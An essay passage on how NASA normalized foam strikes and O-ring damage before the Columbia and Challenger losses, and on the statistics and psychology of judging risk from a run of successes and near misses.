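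NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramps would not shed foam on the next flight. It had counted losses over only 61 flights, which left out three earlier losses, and had treated the two ramps as equally likely to fail. One loss in 61 flights is 1.6 percent, and dividing that between two ramps gives 0.8 percent, which would explain the estimate. But NASA already had four ramp losses on record and usable pictures from about 70 flights, which would have given a risk of about 6 percent even without the evidence the board found later.

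The agency's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned Smelser's reasoning. The participants agreed to call foam an accepted risk instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue," and STS-113 flew with an unchanged tank. The readiness documents for STS-107 did not discuss foam. Program rules did not require this, because the foam loss on STS-112 had been classified only as an "action."

### The strike on Columbia

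Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. Almost 82 seconds later, foam from the left bipod ramp struck its left wing. Based on the board's figures for the foam's volume, density and speed, the piece weighed about 1.7 pounds and carried about 12,700 foot-pounds of energy, about two million times the impact energy that the original design required the heat shield to withstand.

NASA's photo analysts found the strike the next day. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the climb, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team and used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam had cut into the tiles. Crater's estimate increases with the size, density and speed of the debris and decreases with the strength of the tiles.

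Engineers had tested the Crater model with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, fired at single tiles. The foam that hit Columbia had a volume of about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. Its density and speed were within the tested range, but the team used a diameter of 6 inches, and the model had been validated only up to 2 inches. The Boeing engineer who ran the program had used it twice before and had doubts about using it for this strike.

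Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tiles. The team discounted this result because the program had overestimated damage in the small tests and did not account for the dense layer at the bottom of each tile. But nobody had checked whether Crater would also overestimate the damage from a much larger piece of foam.

The team used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, for the carbon panels on the wing. It predicted that debris would penetrate at impact angles above 15 degrees. In the only scenario in which the foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that a panel could withstand a foam strike at up to 21 degrees, exactly the limit they needed to clear that scenario. They did no further analysis to support it. Some of them were uneasy about this, but the team concentrated on the tiles.

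### The requests for pictures

The uncertainty made pictures of the wing more important, and the US military had equipment that could photograph an orbiter in space. The board counted three requests for such pictures. On the second day of the flight, Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for them. On the sixth day, Bob White, a manager at a contractor, passed on his engineers' concerns to Lambert Austin at NASA. The same day, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, emailed his engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

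Hale and Austin contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had not asked the Debris Assessment Team, which was analyzing the strike. Notes from that day record her saying that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage.

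The engineers did not know that the refusal was partly a response to Hale's call and not necessarily a final answer to their own request. They heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, but they could not prove that need without pictures to establish how bad the damage was. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

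On January 24, so many people came to hear the team's findings that some stood in the hallway. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater far outside its tested range, but concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later, Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, summarized the findings for Ham's team without the charts, and mentioned the uncertainty. Ham asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and McCormack said yes. The official minutes did not mention the strike.

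Columbia broke up on February 1, 16 minutes before it was due to land. The board concluded that the foam had broken through the heat shield near the lower half of the eighth carbon panel on the left wing, and that hot air had then melted the wing from the inside. Investigators later fired a block of foam at a shuttle wing panel at about the speed of the strike, and it smashed a hole in the panel.

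NASA also did not test the belief that nothing could be done during the flight. At the board's request, it later studied whether astronauts could have patched the wing or Atlantis could have rescued the crew. The board thought that such a plan might have saved them. NASA would have had to find the damage within days, so that the crew could start saving oxygen and water.

### What had changed since Challenger

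The board concluded that the histories of foam and O-ring damage had followed "identical trajectories" and that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan helped write that comparison, so the emails and logs from 2003 are a better test of it than the board's conclusion. They show a similar cycle of signals, reviews and acceptance. They also show that engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of managers having to prove that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had been unable to prove that Challenger's joint would fail, and Rocha's team could not prove that the foam had damaged Columbia's wing.

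Information also got lost as it passed up to managers. Before Challenger, Marshall cut an 18-page O-ring analysis to one page. In 2003, managers heard a short summary instead of seeing the engineers' charts. Safety staff attended the meetings but did not challenge the conclusions. According to *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, they often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis.

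NASA made many of the changes that the Rogers Commission recommended, but later cuts and outsourcing undid some of them. One of the reforms also made foam strikes easier to ignore. After Challenger, NASA introduced the "in-family" category for familiar problems so that new and serious ones would get more attention, which left less for the familiar ones. Engineers had seen foam strikes before, so each one counted as familiar even though the design did not allow any.

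NASA came to accept foam strikes and O-ring erosion in similar but not identical ways. Before the shuttle first flew, NASA already expected launch and re-entry to wear the heat shield and had budgeted for replacing tiles, which made it easy to treat foam damage as part of the same maintenance work. NASA had no such repair budget to make O-ring erosion look normal, and it had officially rated the joint as a part whose failure could kill the crew.

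The formal barriers also failed in different ways. Marshall placed a launch constraint on the O-rings and then waived it flight after flight. Foam had no comparable constraint, but the rules for in-flight anomalies should have had a similar effect. At first, engineers closed each anomaly before the next launch. In 1992, NASA flew STS-45 with a foam anomaly still open. After STS-87, it flew ten more times with one open, and after STS-112, it did not open a foam anomaly at all.

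Engineers also dissented less about foam over the years than Thiokol's engineers did before Challenger. Thiokol's engineers wrote increasingly worried memos and recommended against launching. The board found no similar trail of memos about foam. Even during Columbia's flight, the engineers who wanted pictures did not say that the crew was in danger. Rocha accepted the damage assessment on January 26 after talking to Boeing's analysts, and the next day he and other engineers agreed that there was no safety issue.

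### Whether the pattern is visible only in hindsight

The board warned against judging this history with hindsight. Engineers looked at each strike separately, and most flights after a ramp loss had no new ramp loss, so warning signs alternated with reassuring ones. A *Space.com* article, *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, quotes the board's view that signals managers lacked, such as trend analysis, might have changed their minds before both accidents.

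Investigators were more likely to find ramp losses on Columbia because it had been equipped for longer than most other orbiters with a camera that photographed the tank. The bipod was visible on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, compared with 14 of Discovery's 30. This difference made the pattern of known losses misleading. Five of the seven happened on Columbia, and the board at first suspected that NASA had missed an obvious trend.

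Hindsight also makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. Engineers who worried about the strike mostly discussed damaged tiles, a burned landing-gear door, or two flat tires. Those who ran landing simulations did not consider that Columbia might break up on re-entry.

Before the Columbia accident, people could already see that foam loss violated a written requirement, and people at NASA had raised many of the objections made afterward. The team that investigated STS-27R had recommended design changes to stop debris or limit its damage, and noted that better records would make trends easier to follow. In October 2002, the photo analysts wanted to classify the foam loss on STS-112 as an anomaly.

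On January 21, Ham looked at the reasons for flying STS-113 and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." She was mainly concerned with whether managers could use the same reasons to clear the next launch, which she was helping to manage. The next day, she asked whether foam was too light to endanger an orbiter. Austin answered "NO" and explained that foam damage could destroy part of the orbiter's structure. Calvin Schomburg, the tile specialist whom managers trusted most, was not an expert on the carbon panels. He agreed that a large enough piece could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, but then wrote that similar pieces had left only shallow gouges and that he expected the same this time.

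The managers expected Columbia to land safely, so these emails do not show that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. But they knew that foam could destroy an orbiter, and they judged this strike by earlier ones when they could have asked for pictures.

NASA had also called foam loss an accepted risk, a label for dangers it could not completely eliminate. But foam loss from the bipod ramps turned out to be a danger it could eliminate. The Return to Flight Task Group, which reviewed NASA's changes after the accident, reported that the modified tanks had no bipod ramps.

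## What a run of successes shows about risk

When Jerry Smelser told the 2002 readiness review that foam had never endangered an orbiter in 112 flights, he was offering real evidence. A safe flight is evidence that a vehicle is safe because a safe vehicle is more likely to return than a dangerous one. How strong that evidence is depends on how much more likely the safe vehicle is to return. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk of loss returns 99 percent of the time, and one with a 1 in 100,000 risk returns 99.999 percent of the time, so an observer can learn almost nothing from one safe landing about which of the two it is.

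### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose every flight has the same probability p of ending in disaster, and the result of one flight doesn't affect the next. The chance of surviving one flight is 1 − p, the chance of surviving two is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of surviving n flights is (1 − p)^n. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch. Here is how likely that record was at different levels of risk.

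| True risk per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 (4%) | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

By the time of the Challenger launch in January 1986, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. If the risk of losing one had been 1 in 25 on each flight, the chance of that record would still have been better than one in three.

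The same formula shows which levels of risk a clean record can rule out. Statisticians often treat a result as surprising if it would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 24 flights without a loss, the bound is about 11.7 percent. If the risk per flight were any higher, 24 flights would include at least one loss more than 95 percent of the time. This is different from saying that the risk has a 95 percent chance of being below 11.7 percent.

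After n flights without a failure, the bound on the risk p is roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 24 flights the approximation gives 12.5 percent, which is slightly too high, but it improves as n grows. It works for any repeated trial with a constant risk, including attempts by an AI agent in training. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100 takes about 300 flights without a failure, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000, or more than 800 years of daily launches.

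### Where the risk estimates came from

Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The flight record was weak evidence for choosing between these estimates. Twenty-four flights without losing a shuttle were almost certain under the managers' estimate and 79 percent likely under the engineers', so the record favored the managers' estimate by only about 1.27 to 1. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely would have ended up 56 percent confident in the managers' estimate. Columbia's loss brought the total to two shuttles lost in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57.

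IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the managers' number, which did not come from flight experience, through a series of safety studies that NASA needed before it could launch a spacecraft carrying plutonium. A contractor, J. H. Wiggins, found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically in between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 launches. The committee overseeing the study set this history aside, partly because it included motors that were 10 to 20 years old, and assumed a risk of 1 in 1,000 for each shuttle booster. It also asked for a second calculation at 1 in 10,000. In 1983, another contractor, Teledyne, found no quantitative justification for these numbers and said the historical record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's 1985 study put the risk of a fracture in the motor case or its joints at 1 in 100,000.

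Five weeks after the Challenger accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional committee that the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000. He said the agency had relied on engineering judgment because it didn't feel it had the statistical data. If the risk per flight had been that low, the chance of a loss in the first 25 flights would have been only about 1 in 4,000.

NASA had a reasonable objection to statistics. In a 1985 study, NASA said that verifying numerical estimates would take an impractical amount of testing, which is true of an estimate as low as 1 in 100,000. Will Willoughby, who had headed reliability and safety for the Apollo moon program, argued that a test captures only particular conditions and can give people a false sense of security. But successful flights also happen under particular conditions. Feynman noticed that NASA was inconsistent because it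 refused to estimate risk from the history of rocket failures, yet cited the historical success of crewed flight as a reason for confidence.

### What to believe before the first flight

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for predicting the next result from a run of past ones. Under his rule of succession, the chance of failure on the next trial after n successes and no failures is 1/(n + 2). For the shuttle after 24 successful flights, that is 1 in 26, or 3.8 percent.

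Laplace's rule starts with every risk p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each success makes high risks less likely, and after n successes the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The prediction is the average of p under those weights. To calculate it, divide the integral of p(1 − p)^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), by the integral of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). The result is 1/(n + 2), the same as the failure rate in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

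Before the first launch, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, which makes sense only for someone who knows nothing about rockets. Engineers, who know more, can replace Laplace's two imaginary trials with a better starting estimate, called a prior. Suppose an engineer's background knowledge is roughly equivalent to having seen 100 earlier flights with one failure. After 24 clean shuttle flights, the estimate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 124. With a prior of four failures in 100, it would fall from 4 percent to 3.2 percent. In both cases, the estimate depends far more on the prior than on the 24 flights.

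A manager as confident as if they had seen one failure in 100,000 flights would barely change their risk estimate after 24 successes. Even the loss of Challenger would raise the estimate only to about 1 in 50,000. A prior this strong needs very good engineering evidence.

The best starting point for estimating the boosters' risk was the record of other solid rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, because the total included early flights that exposed design errors. He thought special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle carried two boosters, so the risk per launch was about twice each of these figures.

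After the accident, *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, by the National Research Council's Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, described how to adjust such a figure. The analyst starts with a failure rate of 1 in 25 for a pair of mature boosters and considers how the new design differs from the old ones. The second O-ring in the shuttle's joint was a reason to lower the estimate for the joint, and the shape of the joint's insulation was a reason to raise it. *An improved approach for flight readiness assessment* proposes a more detailed version, in which engineers model the physics of a particular failure and then update the resulting probabilities with test and flight experience.

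NASA took more reassurance from the Titan rocket's record than the record justified. More than a thousand joints without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the chance that any one joint would fail. The shuttle had six field joints, so even if the two designs had been identical, the upper bound for a flight would have been about 1.8 percent, or 1 in 55.

### When conditions change

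All of this assumes that the risk stays the same from flight to flight. Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F, but the 24 earlier shuttle flights had tested them only at 53°F or above.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley examined this problem in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using only data available on the night before the launch. They had damage records for 23 flights, because the boosters from one flight had been lost at sea. Each flight had six field joints, so the records covered 138 joints, at temperatures from 53°F to 81°F.

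Their introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, shows how the people on the prelaunch call missed the effect of temperature. They looked only at the seven flights with damaged field joints and thought the 16 flights without joint damage would add no information. Of the seven, the coldest flight had three incidents of damage, one of the warmest had two, and the five in between had one each. Plotted against temperature, these points form a shallow U with no obvious trend.

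All 16 flights without damage had launched at 66°F or warmer. Across all 23 flights, damage appeared on all four launched below 65°F but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights were distributed at random, the four coldest would all be damaged only about once in 250 times. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since anyone choosing 65°F as the dividing line has already seen the results, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

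In *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster*, Dixon argues that the engineers could probably have won their case for a delay with a proper plot or statistical analysis. It would certainly have helped, but no shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the data couldn't show whether a colder launch was safe or unsafe.

To estimate the risk at 31°F, Dalal and his colleagues used logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no results. The model describes damage in terms of its odds, the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds changes by the same amount with every degree:

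ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature

Simonoff (1999) fits this model to a version of the data with nine damaged O-rings out of 138 and gets a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156. Each degree of cooling therefore raises the odds of damage by about 12 percent. The fitted probability for each O-ring is about 3 percent at 75°F and 14 percent at 60°F. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* calculates a probability of 82 percent at 31°F.

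The Research Council panel counted only erosion, so it excluded two joints on a warm flight where gas had leaked past the ring without eroding it. Excluding them made the estimated effect of temperature stronger and raised the estimate at 31°F to 95 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 50 to 100 percent.

Damage to one ring would not necessarily destroy the shuttle, so the panel worked through the further failures that would have to follow. Hot gas had leaked past about 29 percent of the eroded primary rings, and in about 29 percent of those cases it had also eroded the secondary ring or affected it with heat. Multiplying 0.95 by both figures gives a probability of about 0.08 per joint that the secondary ring would be damaged. Nobody knew how often a damaged secondary ring would fail, because none had. If it failed a quarter of the time, the risk would be about 2 percent per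 joint and 11 percent for all six, near the top of the panel's range of 1 to 12 percent.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and that it would have fallen to about 2 percent if NASA had waited until the joints reached 60°F. NASA could have removed most of the calculated risk without redesigning anything, though 2 percent was still far above the managers' official figure.

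These estimates go far beyond the data. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the extrapolation "enormous." The earlier flights covered a range of 28 degrees, and the launch was 22 degrees colder than the coldest of them. The statistician Michael Lavine objected in 1991 that other reasonable curves gave quite different estimates at 31°F. Draper (1995) reports in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* that when Lavine assumed little more than that joints failed independently and that cold never made damage less likely, the data were compatible with any erosion probability from 33 to 100 percent.

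The lower figure follows from the coldest flight, on which two of the six field joints had eroded. If colder weather could only make erosion more likely, at least a third of the joints could be expected to erode at 31°F.

Draper tested the objection with six models, five that included temperature and one that assumed it had no effect. The five gave almost identical estimates between 53°F and 81°F, the range with data, but their average estimates at 31°F ran from 54 to 97 percent. The model with no temperature effect predicted 5 percent. Draper gave all six equal weight at the start, but the data reduced the probability of the no-effect model to 0.5 percent. Combining the models gave a 90 percent interval from 33 to 100 percent, compared with 50 to 100 percent in the original analysis. Draper calculated that the available information about 31°F was equivalent to roughly one observation of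 one joint at that temperature.

Lavine was right that the original analysis was too precise, but that didn't make the launch safer, because greater uncertainty about a dangerous condition makes both higher and lower risks plausible. If the chance of erosion was only a third, the bottom of Lavine's range, and the rest of the panel's calculation is unchanged, the risk of losing the shuttle was about 4 percent. That figure still depends on the guess that a damaged secondary ring fails a quarter of the time, but nobody had the evidence to justify a much lower guess.

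### When damage goes uncounted

A record of 24 successful shuttle flights and no failures counts every safe landing the same. A flight that returned with clean O-rings is one success, and so is a flight on which gas burned past the first ring and reached the second. But O-ring damage measures how much of the safety margin a flight used up, and it is far more common than disaster, so it provides much more data.

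Feynman argued that if the real risk of failure were around 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, flights would produce only a string of successes. If the risk were much higher, troubles and near failures would appear within a reasonable number of flights, and one could estimate the risk from them with ordinary statistics. The shuttle had many troubles and near failures.

The panel's chain of steps shows roughly what NASA could have learned this way. Across the 23 flights, none of which lost a shuttle, seven of 138 field-joint primary rings had eroded, about 5 percent. Multiplying by the same two figures of 29 percent, and by the guess of one in four for the last step, gives a risk of about 0.1 percent per joint, or 0.6 percent (around 1 in 160) per flight. This estimate covers only field joints and flights in the mostly warm weather of the past. The calculation is crude, but its result is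 close to the engineers' estimate and hundreds of times higher than the managers'.

The Audit committee noted that the secondary ring had been exposed to erosion so rarely that its record was not comparable to a thousand successes without a failure. NASA had only engineering evidence to justify relying on the ring, and that evidence was poor because the agency's own tests had shown the joint opening too far for the ring to seal.

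An absence of partial damage doesn't prove that a system has plenty of margin, because some failures happen without any earlier signs. Counting damage helps only if the damage is a step toward disaster. Scuffed paint on a booster would also be common, for example, but counting scuffs wouldn't help anyone estimate the risk of a joint failing.

### When the standard moves

A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety if people change what counts as a success, or if each flight departs further from the design than the ones before it. Feynman found an example of the first problem in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. NASA's original aviation rule counted any crack as a failure, and engineers could approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice that long without failing.

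Blades then began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for all the blades at that same time. Officials defended this as cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and the limit was less than half that time. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. NASA had based its argument on the best sample and dropped the requirement for twice the running time. The crack found at 1,375 seconds could also have started well before then, because engineers had last seen those blades intact at 1,100 seconds. Later tests found cracks as early as 1,150 seconds.

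O-ring damage varied widely across the 24 successful flights. Most of those flights had intact field joints, so they couldn't show whether a shuttle was safe to fly with damaged ones. The upper bound on the risk is much higher when it is calculated from only the flights that had damaged joints.

| Flights before Challenger | Number, all without a loss | 95% upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 24 | 11.7% |
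| Known damage in a field joint | 7 | 35% |
| Gas past a primary ring in a field joint | 2 | 78% |
| Joints colder than 53°F | 0 | None |

Two safe landings were too few to rule out a risk as high as 78 percent from flying with leaking primary rings, but that figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the actual risk.

Similarly, only a few of Smelser's 112 flights count as evidence. The danger to Columbia came from large pieces of foam off the bipod ramp, and investigators eventually found six earlier flights on which the left ramp had lost foam. Six safe landings give an upper bound of 39 percent on the risk, compared with 2.6 percent for 112. Smelser didn't know about all six, but flights on which the ramp stayed intact couldn't show whether an orbiter would survive being hit by foam from it.

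### When experience deserves trust

Experience still deserves serious attention, because engineers' predictions can be badly wrong. During the Apollo program, according to IEEE Spectrum, General Electric estimated that NASA had less than a 5 percent chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home. NASA's administrator ended the work because he feared that publishing such numbers could do harm. Astronauts later landed and returned safely on six out of seven attempts. If each attempt had had only a 5 percent chance of success, the odds against that record would have been millions to one. The program may have improved after the estimate was made, but the estimate was no longer credible after those landings.

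A short run of successes can refute a claim that disaster is likely, but it cannot establish that disaster is extremely rare, which is what NASA needed from its 24 shuttle flights. A few dozen successes are useful evidence for an activity where people can tolerate a failure every ten or twenty attempts, but they are a weak basis for accepting a known fault in a vehicle carrying seven people.

People also learn more from experience when they keep examining what they fly. James Ehl, a NASA safety official, told IEEE Spectrum that 28 shuttle flights had not produced 28 times as much data as one. NASA normally stopped collecting data on components once it had certified them, so he thought it had perhaps three or four tests from the first development flights. Later flights could still show whether the shuttle came back, but not how close an unmeasured part had come to failing.

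The shuttle's main engines give a stronger reason to rely on experience, despite the trouble with their turbine blades. By 1986 they had run for about 250,000 seconds, on the ground and in flight, with perhaps 16 serious failures, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. Feynman credited this to engineers who studied each failure, tested possible causes on special rigs and changed the design. The later running time was good evidence about risk because it tested these changes under conditions close to real flight.

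Feynman allowed for at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds of engine operation. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so this implied a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission from unknown problems alone. NASA management put the total risk from the engines at 1 in 100,000. For a single engine, 250,000 seconds amounted to only about 500 missions, and even if all of them had been flawless, the upper bound on the risk per mission would still have been about 3 in 500.

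## How people and organizations learn from near misses

Twenty-four safe flights justify only a little confidence, but people rarely calculate how much. Psychologists and management researchers have used experiments, decades of launch and airline records, and interviews with people who do dangerous work to study what people conclude instead.

### Trimming the margin

In *Challenger: Fine-tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), the management scholars William Starbuck and Frances Milliken describe three ways to interpret a success. People may think it leaves the chance of the next success unchanged, as with coin tosses. They may think it makes the next success less likely, because a team that has just succeeded gets careless. Or they may think it makes the next success more likely, because it shows that the team is competent. Starbuck and Milliken argued that NASA's managers had come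 to reason in the third way.

That confidence becomes dangerous when people act on it. After a run of successes, the spare strength in a design starts to look like waste, and managers who need to save time or money ask for less of it. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning. Each cut makes failure a little more likely, but the people making the cuts see only another success, so they keep cutting until something fails.

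A hypothetical example shows how a record of success can mislead. Suppose a program starts with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster per flight, and after each success its managers trim enough safety margin to raise the risk by a tenth. Each increase is too small to notice, but the increases compound. By the 45th flight the risk is 6.6 percent, 66 times the starting level, and more than half of such programs would have had a disaster. A program that kept its original margins would have about a 96 percent chance of completing all 45 flights without one. If a program that trimmed its margins had not yet had a disaster, each success would give its managers more reason to feel confident even as the next flight became more dangerous.

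Starbuck and Milliken based their argument on a single disaster, which they already knew had happened. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2013 study that used a longer record of the shuttle program. Robin Dillon and three colleagues charted the anomalies that NASA reported before and after each shuttle accident. NASA reported far more anomalies on early missions than on the later missions leading up to each disaster. Dillon and her colleagues thought it more likely that NASA had stopped reporting things it now regarded as normal than that engineers had been fixing the problems.

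### How people judge a lucky escape

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people treat luck as success. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped some precautions, including investigating a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the same trouble destroyed the mission.

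The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after the success and the near miss, and clearly lower ones after the failure. The lower ratings after the failure are ordinary outcome bias. The similar ratings for the other two versions are more surprising, because only the near miss had shown that the flaw was real. If anything, participants should have rated the manager lower after the near miss than after the success.

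Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm might wreck it. Everyone received the same figures on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive and felt that driving was less risky.

Taking bolder risks after a near miss is a mistake if the risk is already known, because three lucky escapes don't make the next storm less dangerous. If the risk is uncertain, surviving some storms is weak evidence that it is lower than feared, and a slightly bolder choice can be reasonable.

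Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin partly answered this objection in a study of hurricanes, *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). They found that people who knew of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. In a second experiment, on whether to evacuate, they varied the stated probability of damage, and near-miss information still had a strong effect. Professional risk experts, like the general public, behaved less protectively after near misses, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

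Some near misses do frighten people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, limit the term to "chance-dependent good outcomes," which excludes disasters that someone averts by a heroic last-minute effort. They found that people who see such an outcome as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger and take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazard.

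In Crisis Response Journal, the researchers call a near miss "resilient" if it reassures people and "vulnerable" if it alarms them. The same event can be seen either way. If a falling tree lands a few feet from a house, the owner can conclude that the house came through the storm or that the tree nearly killed someone. After the cold shuttle flight of January 1985, Boisjoly saw a joint that had almost failed, while Thiokol called the same damage acceptable in its briefing.

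In an experiment, the researchers decide how to describe the near miss, but at work the description often comes from people who have a schedule to keep and therefore a reason to prefer a reassuring one. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, a commentary for workplace health specialists, calls the research "unequivocal" in showing that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. That is a little too strong, because the studies come largely from one group of researchers and ask people about imagined hurricanes and spacecraft.

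### What small samples leave out

Other research found a similar result without near misses. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev asked 100 students to choose between simple gambles. Half read a description of the possible results and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons on a screen. Each click produced one result from that button's gamble, and they could click as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

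One problem gave students a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss is 3.2 points, slightly more than the certain loss. Of the students who had read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had learned by clicking. The students who clicked behaved as if they gave the rare loss less weight than its probability warranted, whereas people who read about a small probability tend to give it too much.

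This happened largely because the students didn't click very often. The median student drew about 15 results, or about seven from each button. With a 10 percent chance of a loss on each draw, 48 percent of students who drew seven times from the gamble would see no loss at all. Another 37 percent would see exactly one, and a rate of one in seven makes the gamble look worse than it is. These errors balance out across a large group, so the average estimate of the probability is correct, but the students who saw no loss had no reason to turn the gamble down.

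Small samples are only part of the explanation. Hertwig and his colleagues found that later draws influenced choices more than earlier ones, so a loss seen at the start could have less effect. Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart had people view samples that matched the true odds exactly, and the difference between the two ways of learning shrank but didn't disappear (*Are Probabilities Overweighted or Underweighted When Rare Outcomes Are Experienced (Rarely)?*, 2009).

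Organizations usually have both a description of a risk and their own experience with it. NASA had officially rated the booster joint as capable of destroying the shuttle, and it also had experience flying with the joint. In *Effects of Feedback and Complexity on Repeated Decisions from Description* (2011), Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez gave people a written description of a gamble, then let them play it repeatedly and see the results. Their choices came to resemble those of people who had never had the description. A written warning may therefore lose much of its influence once people have their own results, even if nobody has withdrawn it.

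Mistakes are also easier to correct in the laboratory than in real work. Students could sample the bad result without harm, and more clicking would have corrected their mistake. A shuttle program can't sample failures this way, because each one could mean losing a shuttle.

### The hot stove effect

Experience can also make people too cautious. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, hot or cold. The cat can't find out that most stoves are cold because it has stopped trying them.

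Denrell and March used a mathematical model and simulations to study learners that repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. A learner that overrates an option tries it again, and the next results correct the error, but a learner that underrates an option stays away from it, so the error remains. Over time, these learners come to avoid risky or new options, including some that are better than the ones they choose.

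Suppose a new method gains 10 or loses 10 with equal odds, while the old method always yields 0. A worker keeps using the new method until the losses outnumber the gains. Half of workers will give it up after one try. By the fifth try, about 69 percent will have given it up, although it is no worse on average than the old method.

Under the same rule, experience can make people avoid worthwhile things when losses are small and frequent, or become reckless when losses are large and rare. If the new method were instead a shortcut that gained 1 point on 99 tries out of 100 and lost 1,000 on the other, it would lose about 9 points per try on average. Yet 99 percent of workers would gain on their first try, and about 90 percent would still have seen only gains after ten tries, so most would have had no warning.

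The hot stove effect can even work against safety. If a check takes an hour and catches a serious fault once in a hundred times, the other 99 checks are disappointing. Someone who judges it by early results is likely to drop it before it has caught anything. A near miss can also discourage people from taking a risk only if they experience it as a bad outcome. Participants who rated the lucky spacecraft manager as highly as the successful one did not experience the near miss that way.

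### What launch and airline records show

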